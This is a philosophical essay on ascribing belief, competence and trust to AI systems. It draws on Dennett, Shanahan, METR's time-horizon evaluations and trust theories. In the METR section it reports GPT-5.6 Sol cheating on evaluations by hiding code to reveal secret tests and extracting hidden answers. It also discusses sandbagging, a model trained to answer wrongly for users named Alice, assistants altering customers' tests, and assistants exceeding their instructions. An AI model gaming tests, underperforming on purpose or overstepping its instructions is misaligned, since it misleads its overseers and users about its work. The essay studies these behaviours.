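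Most of the dispute is therefore about the third premise. When a doctor calls a patient contagious, her statement may permit officials to keep him at home. That permission comes from a public-health law, and "contagious" would mean the same without that law. Similarly, "this is a faulty adder" might be a plain description, to which consumer law adds the right to a refund. On this view, licences belong to how people use an ascription and not to its content, just as a teacher can encourage a pupil by saying that he can do fractions, although the encouragement is not part of what the sentence means.

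The opponent can support this by placing the ascription after an "if". Someone who says "If Ana is competent, the fair should pay her more" has not told anyone to believe Ana. So issuing a licence is something a speaker does with a sentence, not part of what the sentence means. But the meaning could still involve licences. "If this ticket is valid, you may board" doesn't let anyone board, yet a ticket's validity is little more than what it allows its holder to do. We still have to ask whether "competent" is more like "valid" or more like "contagious".

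Brandom would defend the third premise by saying that a sentence's content consists in the inferences people may draw to it and from it. This makes the premise true, but it raises the problem of which inferences count. If all of them do, then two doctors who disagree about the law on quarantine mean different things by "contagious", which is hard to believe. If only some do, Brandom needs a way to choose them, and an opponent will leave out the ones that involve permission.

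A better defence is to take away the surrounding rules and see what remains. Without consumer law, the owner of the faulty adder would have no right to a refund, but 5 would still be the wrong answer to 57 + 68. Similarly, someone can consistently call a locksmith competent and warn people not to trust her, because she may be a burglar. They can also deny that you have any complaint if she leaves you standing outside, because she may never have agreed to help. Trust and complaint thus require goodwill or a commitment, as Baier and Hawley thought, and are not part of what "competent" means. But it is hard to understand someone who calls the locksmith competent and denies that she has failed when she tries to open a door and it stays shut.

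An example in Dennett's 1973 essay separates this standard from prediction. A man asks whether a calculator will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6. You work it out on paper and say yes. He replies, "I know that it *should*, but *will* it?" and explains that his wife designed it and is no mathematician. You need the blueprints to predict what the calculator will do, because your calculation showed only what would count as the right answer. The word "should" refers to that answer, and neither of you thinks that the calculator has a duty to give it.

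The opponent can still reply that to call Ana competent is to predict that what she says about mushrooms will usually be true. This is correct, but nobody can know what she says without interpreting the sounds she makes. Suppose someone records only that one of Ana's sounds goes with edible mushrooms and another with poisonous ones, and does the same for Bruno. He can then use either of them to eat safely, but he can't know that the mistakes are mostly Bruno's unless he knows what the two experts were claiming. He could try to predict this from how other speakers use the word "edible", but then he would have to explain how all those speakers could be wrong about a mushroom.

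## Ascribing competence to AI systems

Nobody at the mushroom fair doubts that Ana and Bruno are making claims about mushrooms. A *language model* can also produce sentences about mushrooms, but it is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow which. Philosophers disagree about whether such a program believes anything. If it doesn't, it is unclear in what sense a false sentence is its mistake. Meanwhile, people who build and test language models describe them as able to write software, translate and do mathematics.

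### What BOT knows about Rwanda

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, compared two short conversations. Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so she asks the same question of BOT, a question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Alice might say that they both knew. Shanahan thought that the intentional stance permits this remark, just as it permits us to say that a phone thinks we're in the car park. He considered such remarks harmless as long as nobody takes them seriously enough to tell the phone to try harder. But he denied that BOT "really" knows where Burundi is.

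In Shanahan's account, Bob understands that a person has asked him something, and he means to inform her. He can check what he says by looking at a map or arguing with a friend. BOT contains a language model that calculates which words are likely to come next. The surrounding program gives the model a hidden introduction describing a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI agent, with a few sample questions and answers. The program then adds Alice's question, and the model continues the text. "Burundi" is a likely continuation in the same way that "little star" is a likely continuation of "Twinkle twinkle". Shanahan argued that knowing which words are likely to follow is different from knowing a fact about Africa, since a person can know how "Twinkle twinkle" continues even though the line states no fact.

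In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that his earlier claim that language models do not literally have beliefs was about how people should use the word "belief", not what beliefs are. Some readers had taken him to mean that language models just predict words and so could never have beliefs. He meant that the word is not always appropriate for them, even where it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing. He thinks its "natural home" is among creatures that change what they do after finding something out. A person who is asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't. A system that takes in images comes a little closer, as does one that can retrieve web pages or run programs, and one that controls a robot could walk over to the pot. According to Shanahan, the word "belief" needs fewer caveats at each step.

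This makes his position less opposed to the prediction-only view than it first appears. Most of what BOT lacks is further behaviour. If someone empties the pot, we can predict that a person who looks again will change her answer, but we can't predict that BOT will. His caution also applies less strongly to systems that can act on files and programs, as many could by 2026.

### A new name for Robespierre

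In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue that interpretivism gives us some reason to credit language models with beliefs and intentions. They begin with the opposite view, *bibliotechnism*, which holds that a language model is like a library or a photocopier in that it passes on what people have written but adds no content of its own. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare, because it is causally linked to someone who was writing about him. Lederman and Mahowald think that bibliotechnism can explain even sentences that nobody has written before. The words come from human text, and the model puts them together intelligibly because the human text was intelligible.

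New names are harder for bibliotechnism to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked OpenAI's model GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre. But if nobody had ever called him Marion Starlight, the name can't have got its reference from the model's training text.

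A bibliotechnist might say that the meaning comes from the people who trained the model, the people who built it, the user or the reader. Lederman and Mahowald see difficulties with all of these. If a random process had generated the user's request, no user would have meant anything by it, yet "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre. They find the appeal to readers the most promising, but a reader can also understand a sentence that the wind has blown into the sand, and Lederman and Mahowald don't think those marks mean anything.

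A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 intends the name to stand for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald's version of interpretivism asks whether a system's behaviour is *well explained* by supposing that it is rational and has such intentions. Roughly, the explanation must be sufficiently simpler than its rivals and predict accurately enough in a wide enough range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. On this view, we should say that someone buying coffee wants coffee, because an explanation in terms of her cells would be far more complicated without being accurate enough to make up for it. Gravity explains an apple's fall as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and predicts it more accurately, so we shouldn't say that the apple has that desire.

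Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion is modest. Suppose you are 40 per cent confident in interpretivism. You think the Starlight case raises the chance that language models have beliefs from 50 to 80 per cent if interpretivism is true, and leaves it at 10 per cent if interpretivism is false. Your overall confidence that they have beliefs should then rise from 26 to 38 per cent. The whole increase depends on interpretivism possibly being true, so someone certain that it is false should not become more confident. They also note that rabbits and spiders have beliefs, so a system can have beliefs without being especially intelligent.

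One conversation is also weak evidence of how a model behaves across a wide range of circumstances. Suppose a user returns to the same point in the conversation ten times and asks who Starlight is. If the answer is always Robespierre, that supports the ascription. If it is sometimes Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and died on the same day, it is doubtful that GPT-4 had a settled intention to refer to either of them. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that much more work is needed to establish how reliably models can do such things.

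### When a model plays a part

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Google DeepMind researchers Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) took their test of belief, predictive success, from Dennett. They examined how to check a *deception detector*, a method of telling when an AI system is trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Checking one requires examples already known to be deceptive or honest, and researchers can't label those examples without knowing what the system believes and wants. Smith and colleagues concluded that researchers do not yet have such examples.

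They compare the problem to interpreting a dog that whines at the door but, once outside, just plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door, or it may be trying to convince its owner that it needs the toilet. One test is to see what it does when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it goes on whining as before, it is probably acting from habit. Researchers can vary a language model's circumstances much more easily than a dog's, but doing so may change what the model believes.

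One of Smith and colleagues' examples comes from MASK, a published test of honesty in language models. The instructions describe the model as a secret agent who guards documents under the White House. After a security breach, the President asks whether everything is safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied like a character in a thriller, describing its own ramrod posture before assuring him that all the documents were secure. Under MASK's rules, this reply is dishonest. But the stage directions suggest that Gemini was producing fiction, and an actor isn't deceiving anyone by speaking false lines. When they asked Gemini what job the author of such a scenario probably had, it commonly guessed AI safety researcher. When they told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

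In another experiment, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model. This time it was very hard to get Gemini to drop the new identity, although convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen sometimes worked. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They inferred that telling Gemini it was Qwen had changed what it believed about itself, so when it said it was Qwen, it was wrong but not lying.

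Smith and colleagues identify three reasons why it is harder to ascribe beliefs to language models than to animals. First, a model's beliefs depend heavily on context, as Gemini's belief about its identity did. Second, we know much less about what a model wants. We can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and infer its beliefs from its actions, but with a model we often have to guess both the belief and the desire. Third, a chatbot does little except produce text. If a person contradicts herself, we can look at how she acts, but if a chatbot does, we have only two pieces of text and no obvious reason to prefer one as evidence of what it believes.

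These problems don't refute interpretivism, but they make the ascriptions less useful. We can say that Gemini believes it is Qwen *in this conversation* and predict its next few replies quite well, but an ascription that applies only to one conversation supports far fewer predictions than a typical ascription to a person. A person's beliefs usually stay the same from one place to another, so when we learn what Ruth believes about the shop, we can use it to predict her behavior all day.

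Competence seems more stable. Smith and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. If the model answers everyone else correctly, it is natural to say that it can answer the questions but doesn't for Alice. We can say this without deciding whether it wants to mislead her or has merely acquired a reflex.

Looking inside the model might help settle such questions. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should try to interpret a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. One central challenge, which he calls *thought logging*, is to build a system that records all the relevant attitudes of an AI over time. A reliable log would show whether Gemini believed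 it was guarding the White House, but building one requires a rule for deciding when an internal state counts as a belief, and philosophers disagree about the rule. Smith and colleagues think that an explicit internal representation may be enough for a belief but isn't necessary. If they are right, a log that records only explicit representations could miss some of what a model believes.

### From a test score to a competence

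Most claims about what AI systems can do start from test scores. Suppose a model answers 180 out of 200 questions correctly in a licensing exam for pharmacists. If the examiners drew the questions at random from a large bank, we can be about 95 per cent confident that the model would get between 86 and 94 per cent of the whole bank right. This is a prediction about more questions of the same kind. Someone who calls the model competent in pharmacy goes further. She assumes that it didn't get its marks in some irrelevant way, such as by having the answer key in its training text. She also expects it to do well at the work the exam is meant to represent, such as noticing that two of a patient's medicines are dangerous together.

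*Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) defines a capability, roughly, as a detailed specification of the behaviour that people expect of a model. Engineers expect a system that has learned from examples to make occasional mistakes, so one wrong answer doesn't show that it lacks a capability. They measure its failure rate for each capability separately. Suppose 40 of the exam questions were about children's doses and the model made all 20 of its mistakes there. Its failure rate would be 50 per cent on children's doses and zero on everything else, but the overall score of 90 per cent would not show this.

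On this approach, a standard of correctness is part of the capability from the start, since nobody can calculate a failure rate without one.

Another problem is that a low score shows that a model lacks a competence only if we assume something about what the model was aiming at, which Smith and colleagues found hard to determine. Many philosophers have been tempted to say that someone can do a thing if she would succeed whenever she tried. A pharmacist who sleeps through the exam will fail it without having lost her competence, because she wasn't trying. It is less clear what trying would be for a language model. Researchers worry that a model might *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, for instance because a low score makes its developers more likely to release it.

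Inferring from an exam result that someone can do the work depends on facts about the candidates. Examiners know from long experience what mistakes people tend to make. A person who can explain why two medicines are dangerous together will nearly always recognise the pair on a prescription, so a few questions can stand in for hundreds of tasks. Nobody has comparable experience of the mistakes a new language model makes.

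van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, discuss a psychological test in which a child finds a pencil in a box of Smarties, a brand of sweets. The child has to say what a friend who hasn't seen inside will think the box contains. We have a good idea of what the test measures in people, because we know from our own experience what it is like to keep someone else's false belief separate from our own. It is far less clear what the test measures in a language model, which may be relying on relations between the words in the question.

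Van Dijk and colleagues also warn against drawing hasty conclusions from failures, since people make all sorts of reasoning errors and nobody concludes that they can't think. The researchers suggest asking a model the same question several times, with a little randomness in its replies, and rewording the question. The technician did something similar when she repeated the two sums that her device had got wrong.

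The 2025 paper *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that tests designed for humans can mislead when given to models, because models can correctly answer "keystone questions" about a concept without understanding it. The paper calls this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great. For example, a model might correctly explain why two medicines are dangerous together and then approve a prescription for both. The paper calls the problem pervasive and concludes that AI developers need to re-examine whether the benchmarks they trust are valid.

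The example seems to support the prediction-only view, even though the model gives the right answers and still lacks something. We would discover that the model didn't understand the interaction when it approved the prescription, and "it understands" had led us to predict that it wouldn't. Our mistake was to base that prediction on our experience of people. In Ryle's terms, a pass in the exam is an inference ticket that examiners issued for human candidates, and someone has to check separately whether it is valid for a machine.

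### One model and three time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises how well a model does at software tasks with its *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out, the length is how long a person would take, not how long the model runs. METR gives a model many tasks, fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the human time increases, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

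In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. It had detected more cheating than in any other public model tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended on how METR scored such runs:

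| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the time horizon of the best models doubling every four months. At that rate, a 24-fold increase takes about a year and a half.

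The same record can produce such different results depending on how we count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. If we count cheating as failure, its success rate is 40 per cent and its time horizon is probably below 16 hours. If we count cheating as success, its success rate is 80 per cent and its time horizon is well above 16 hours. If we discard the four runs with cheating, it has succeeded on four out of six, or 67 per cent.

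The three figures don't conflict as predictions about future runs. The lowest predicts the length of task Sol will complete by permitted means when it is free to cheat. The highest predicts the length of task it will pass if nobody objects to cheating, and the middle one predicts how it will do on the runs in which it happens not to cheat.

They do conflict if we read them as answers to the further question of what Sol could do with no way to cheat. A run in which it cheated does not show whether it could have solved the task honestly. In the invented example, with the loopholes closed, the model might solve all four tasks it cheated on or none of them, so its success rate could be anything from 40 to 80 per cent. If we count the four as failures, we assume it would solve none. If we discard them, we assume it would solve them as often as it solves the others. The first assumption is better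 if a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, and the second is better if it cheats whenever it sees a chance. We could test this by closing the loopholes and running the tasks again, so here the disagreement is about predictions.

But further runs could not settle what counts as cheating. Two people could agree about everything Sol would do, with loopholes and without, and still disagree about whether extracting the hidden source code counted as completing the task. They would have to consult the rules of the task, as the owner of a calculator consults its specification. A defender of the prediction-only view can answer that "by permitted means" merely sorts the runs, as the packer's label "small" sorts eggs. Still, METR chose its usual rule to fit what it wanted the test to measure, not to make the forecasts more accurate. It had good reason to, since a customer with a real software problem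 has no hidden answer for the model to find.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities, because it has too few long tasks. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain an upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR added that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

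METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It relied on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This conclusion best fits the usual figure of 11.3 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes as roughly on a par with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. So METR judged Sol's competence partly from the record of other models.

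Later work has made individual time-horizon figures look less certain still. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about two minutes and tasks of about thirty. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

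The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human times, which METR had treated as exactly known. Allowing for uncertainty about them changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A time horizon of 11.3 hours could then be anything from about 5 to 26 hours. The trend across models is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one model.

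METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, relaying a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these may have no hidden answer for a model to copy, but METR also has no automatic way to tell success from failure. A test for AI systems is good if experienced evaluators find it useful, and they may not all agree.

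### Will the pattern hold?

People arrange the conditions under which a model is tested. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it handling much shorter tasks in real research than METR's time horizons suggest. He adds that at an 80 per cent success rate, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The data come from the companies themselves, and it is hard to know which of the many differences between company work and a benchmark explains the gap. But if Naam is right, a pattern that held on test tasks has already failed to carry over to research.

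The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had raised a more general objection in a comment on jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay introducing Dennett's ideas to people who work on AI safety. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe predict that a system will do something it has never done before, and they usually explain this by saying that it has the wrong goal.
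2. If "it has a goal" means only that the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, the evidence for the goal is that such predictions have succeeded so far.
3. They have succeeded only in circumstances that people have observed, none of which involved a catastrophe.
4. So something else has to explain why they should go on succeeding in circumstances that are completely new.

Shah suggested that the explanation might come from a system's mechanism, from trends, or from what its training tends to produce. jbkjr replied that we can require an ascription to predict behaviour in new circumstances as well as old. Such an ascription would need to match the causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, and finding it takes assumptions about how the system works. jbkjr thought that these assumptions explain why an ascription will keep working, but don't replace the intentional stance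 as an account of what an agent is. Shah agreed.

Any prediction from past experience faces some version of this objection, but it is more serious for AI systems than for people. You may expect a new colleague to behave sensibly in a fire without ever having seen her in one, because you know how other people behave in fires and she is built much like them. A new language model may have been trained differently from its predecessors, and it resembles people mainly in the text it produces.

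When we say that a model is competent at programming, we are making a claim about how it would perform on tasks that nobody has given it. The view that such a claim is only a prediction allows for this, so the objection concerns only what justifies our believing the claim. Many successes may be weak evidence of competence if they all came from the same narrow range of tasks.

Evidence about mechanism can widen that range. If the technician had opened her device and found a working adding circuit, she could have ruled out the table without trying any new sums. Smith and colleagues make the same point about deception detectors. A detector that works on familiar lies will work on new ones only if it can pick up something they all have in common. Block's look-up machine might produce many lies with no internal feature in common, so identifying some of them from its inner workings would not help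 an engineer spot the rest.

They also warn, like Dennett, against expecting every reliable pattern to have its own mechanism. A chess program may often play *discovered attacks*, in which one piece moves aside so that another can attack, and an opponent can learn to expect them. Yet the program may contain nothing that represents a discovered attack, because each one results separately from its search through possible moves. An engineer who found no "discovered attack" component would be wrong to conclude that the pattern was an accident. She would do better to study the search, where she could learn what sort of position leads to a discovered attack.

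Such evidence could help researchers decide what Sol's cheating implies about its behaviour elsewhere. If they found that Sol looks for hidden answers only when its instructions mention a score, they could expect honest work from it when there was no score to raise. If they found instead that it takes the easiest route to anything resembling success, they should expect it to do the same with a customer's program, perhaps by changing the customer's tests until the program passed. METR had access to Sol's *chain of thought*, the text a model produces while working through a problem. This is useful evidence, but Smith and colleagues caution that such text does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. Even if researchers could trace every step by which Sol found the hidden source code, they would still have to read the instructions to learn whether it was allowed to look.

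## Relying on AI systems and trusting them

Suppose Carla owns a shop and asks an AI system to repair the program that keeps her stock records. She knows such systems sometimes change a program's tests to make it pass. She can still rely on the system if she keeps her own copy of the tests and runs them afterwards. Similarly, a householder can rely on a plumber he thinks is dishonest if he watches him work, but nobody would say he trusts the plumber. Philosophers disagree about whether Carla could trust her AI system even if it never cheated.

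Most of the philosophers discussed in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi 2025) think that trust is reliance plus an extra factor, such as goodwill or commitment. On the *rational choice account*, trust requires only a sufficiently confident prediction. *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Chen 2021) sets out a version with two numbers. Let *m* be how probable Carla thinks it is that the system will do what she needs, and *n* the lowest probability at which she would risk using it. She trusts the system if *m* ≥ *n*. She might set *n* at 0.8 for a draft of her newsletter and at 0.99 for her tax return.

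This account would fit the prediction-only view, since trust would consist of a prediction and a threshold. But it implies that people trust their shelves to hold their books, so many philosophers conclude that it describes reliance rather than trust.

### The case against trusting machines

The usual argument that nobody can properly trust an AI system runs roughly as follows:

1. Trusting someone involves taking her to have goodwill towards you or a commitment to you.
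2. AI systems have neither goodwill nor commitments.
3. So anyone who trusts an AI system has mistaken it for something it is not.

Durán and Pozzi find versions of this argument in work by Ryan and Hatherley. In Ryan's example, you trust a friend with a secret because you think she would not want to wrong you, not merely because gossiping would get her into trouble. A program that keeps your records confidential has no such motive. Ryan concludes that people should drop the phrase "trustworthy AI" or replace it with "reliable AI". Hatherley says you rely on people when you predict what they will do, but trust them when you judge what they ought to do.

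Bryson adds a practical reason. If people come to see AI systems as responsible agents, the companies that build them can blame the systems for harm the companies caused. A bank could tell a customer that its AI had refused her loan, even though people at the bank chose to use the AI.

Dennett's test for desires gives some reason to doubt the second premise. If we can reliably predict a chatbot's replies by supposing that it wants to help, then on his account it does want to help, which sounds rather like goodwill. But he also held that we can take the intentional stance towards a thing without counting it as a member of the moral community. Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, note that some commentators conflate the two and assume that whatever acts intentionally is morally responsible. They propose a stance between the design stance and the intentional stance, for machines that take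 part in joint activities with people but act rationally only within the field they were built for. Even so, they think it makes little sense to blame a computer for breaking down in the middle of an important task.

Chen objects that people now build so many of their plans around navigation systems, lending programs and medical software that calling this mere reliance is less plausible. But being vulnerable to something is not enough for trusting it, and Chen accepts that we are vulnerable to tornadoes without resenting them.

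*Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) raises a more serious difficulty. Accounts that restrict trust to agents also limit our ability to *distrust* anything else. On Hawley's account, you distrust someone when you think she has a commitment and expect her not to meet it. Suppose a judge uses a program to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again, and the defendant knows that such programs have been biased against people like him. If the program has no commitments, he can't distrust it. He can't protect himself by not relying on it either, because the judge is the one relying on it. Ryan could reply that the defendant should distrust the judge or the company that made the program. But they may all be conscientious people who missed the bias, and he would still have something to object to.

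### Intentions that designers build in

Starke and colleagues defend trust in medical AI in *Intentional machines* (2022). They accept that AI systems do not have beliefs and desires as people do, but hold that a machine can carry its makers' intentions. Their example, which Durán and Pozzi explain, is the sociologist Bruno Latour's Berlin key, a house key that you can't take out of the lock until you have locked the door. Because the key helps to enforce a rule about locking up, Starke and colleagues call it an agent in a minimal sense, and they see no reason to deny an AI system the same status.

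In Starke and colleagues' model, trust in medical AI has three aspects: reliability, competence and intentions. Suppose a hospital has a program that examines photographs of moles for cancer. It is reliable if it rarely malfunctions and competent if its diagnoses are accurate. If its mistakes mainly affect patients with dark skin, Starke and colleagues would say that doctors have less reason to trust its intentions.

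But a discriminatory effect is weak evidence of anyone's intentions. The developers may have wanted to help every patient but had too few photographs of dark skin. In that case the program lacks competence with some patients, and attributing intentions to it adds nothing. If the developers did not care about those patients, the bad attitude is theirs, not the program's. Durán and Pozzi also doubt that minimal agency can support the expectations that go with trust. For example, we may expect a landlord to answer for a failure such as an unlocked door, but we don't expect this of a key.

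Chen similarly argues that AI systems have *derived intentionality*, which comes from the people who design and use them. Dennett would have rejected the possible objection that derived intentionality is not enough for trust, because he thought that our own thoughts derive their meaning from natural selection. But a thing with a derived purpose, such as a parking meter, can lack any concern for the person who depends on it.

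Another response is that we trust the people behind the machine. Sutrop holds that talk of trust in AI is really about the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Nickel thinks that a doctor can give a program some of her discretion, for example by letting it estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. The doctor expects the program to work as it should, but its developers are the ones obliged to make it do so. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats trustworthiness as a property of a network in which people still play a fundamental part.

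Durán and Pozzi object that systems that learn can behave in ways their developers could not foresee, so it may be unclear who has let the patient down. This objection does not seem decisive. A dog's owner may be answerable for a bite she did not expect, because she chose to take the dog to a playground. Developers may likewise be answerable for releasing a system whose behaviour they could not predict well enough.

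### Obligations that come from functions

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) propose that an AI is trustworthy if it meets its *function-based obligations*. This requires neither goodwill nor a person behind the machine. Roughly, a system is obliged to do a task when the task is its function, either because somebody designed it for that task or because doing it explains why the system is still in use. The system is trustworthy with regard to that task if its disposition to do it is strong enough.

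A program whose function is to diagnose cancer ought to diagnose it correctly, and it is untrustworthy if it often fails. Simion and Kelp think this explains why policy documents call for AI that is safe, just and explainable, since trustworthy systems often have these properties.

Their account appeals to a thing's function, which also settled which coins the drinks machine in Panama ought to accept.

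But a function-based obligation is probably not an obligation in the sense that matters for trust, since a calculator that *should* display 108 has no duty to do so. If the obligation is only a standard of correctness, then a trustworthy AI is one that reliably meets the standard, and the account has explained competence rather than trust.

Functions can also be bad. Suppose a gang builds a chatbot to persuade pensioners to hand over their savings, and it hardly ever fails. It fulfils its function, so it seems trustworthy. Simion and Kelp could say that it is trustworthy only with regard to fraud, which the pensioners never trusted it to commit. But the pensioners would want to say that the chatbot had failed them, and they can't justify that by appealing to its function.

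A system's obligations could instead come from the role it plays. A chatbot that gives financial advice would then have to meet the norms for financial advisers, whatever its makers wanted. This handles the fraudulent chatbot better, but someone has to decide which role the chatbot is playing and whether the norms for human advisers suit it.

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, thinks their account works elegantly for systems that diagnose cancer, whose function is to represent how things are. But he doubts that it extends straightforwardly to systems whose function is not to represent anything. Carla's assistant is partly such a system, because its job is to change her program as well as describe it.

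### Changing what "trust" means

If the existing concept of trust does not fit machines, people could change it. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* treats this as a problem of *conceptual engineering*, which means asking what a concept should be like to serve its purpose well. It gives the concept of trust four purposes: distinguishing trust from reliance, explaining what people do, keeping track of feelings such as betrayal, and making sense of distrust. The article compares how well these purposes are served by accounts that restrict trust to agents and by accounts that do not, and finds some prominent arguments for the restriction indecisive.

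Ferrario and colleagues suggest a revised notion of trust, which they call *simple trust*. A doctor who starts using a program that recommends treatments checks its recommendations against her own judgement. After enough good results, she may stop checking. On their account, she only relied on the program at first, and began to trust it when she became willing to use it without monitoring it. This describes part of how people treat colleagues as well as machines.

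Durán and Pozzi ask why reliance should need constant monitoring. Most people use lifts for years without inspecting the cable, and it seems odd to say that they are therefore doing more than relying on them. Simple trust may just be reliance without constant monitoring.

Changing the meaning of "trust" also has a drawback. DeCamp and Tilburt fear that if patients talk of trusting accurate software, they will come to value doctors only for their accuracy, even though they also depend on doctors' motives. Companies that sell "trustworthy" AI also benefit from the older meaning, because the word suggests to customers that something cares about them. A revised concept would need to let people distrust machines without giving sellers this advantage, which is difficult because a word tends to keep its old associations when its meaning changes.

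### Competence and alignment

In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (FAccT 2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues ask when users are justified in trusting assistants that carry out long series of actions for them. For instance, a user might ask an assistant to organise a birthday party and let it pay for the venue from her bank account.

They accept that AI systems may lack the motives that trust between people requires. But they think "reliance" isn't quite right either, because reliability suggests regular, predictable behaviour, and complex systems that learn are often hard to predict. Trust between people also involves uncertainty, since the more evidence you have about what someone will do, the less you need to trust her.

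Manzini and colleagues argue that justified trust depends on *competence*, the ability to do the task, and *alignment*, which concerns whether the interests, values or incentives of the assistant, its developer and the user fit together. An assistant could be excellent at finding venues and still steer the user towards ones that pay its developer a commission. Testing how well it can search would not reveal this.

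Both requirements apply to the developer as well as to the assistant. Manzini and colleagues want evidence at three levels: the assistant's design, its developer's practices, and governance by third parties. The party planner could look for a study of whether the assistant favours venues that pay commission, a company rule against taking such payments, and an outside auditor with access to the company's accounts.

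The proposal resembles older accounts of trust between people, but replaces goodwill with alignment. Alignment can be described without attributing feelings to the assistant, which makes it less clear that alignment is more than a further prediction. To say that the assistant is aligned with its user may be to predict that it will choose the venue that suits her even when another would earn its developer more.

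### An assistant that exceeds its instructions

Suppose a company tests a new assistant before release and finds that it does not reliably stay within the scope of its instructions. Such an assistant can, in Manzini and colleagues' terms, be highly competent at the tasks people give it and still be unfit to carry them out unsupervised.

If an AI assistant sometimes exceeds its instructions, does it lack trustworthiness, or have its developers only learned more about what it will do? Much of the judgment that it is untrustworthy is clearly prediction. Suppose it exceeds its instructions in one task out of 200, and a user gives it ten tasks a day. The chance that it will stay within its instructions for a 30-day month is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22 per cent. Given these invented figures, a company might hold the assistant back without asking whether it has any goodwill.

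Why an assistant exceeds its instructions also matters. One assistant might overstep only when the instructions are unclear, and another whenever overstepping would help it finish the task. Even if both overstep equally often in tests, they would behave differently if given clearer instructions or harder tasks. A user has more to fear from the second assistant, because it will overstep when she most needs it not to. This difference in alignment is important, but it is still a difference in what the assistants would do.

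We can predict what an AI system will do without knowing the scope of its task. Suppose a party planner asks her AI assistant to "sort out a venue", and it pays a non-refundable deposit of 500 euros. Her husband says she authorised the payment by giving the assistant access to the account. She says she only wanted suggestions. They could agree about everything the assistant would do in any circumstances and still disagree about whether it had overstepped. To settle this, they would have to consider what she said and what people usually mean by such a request.

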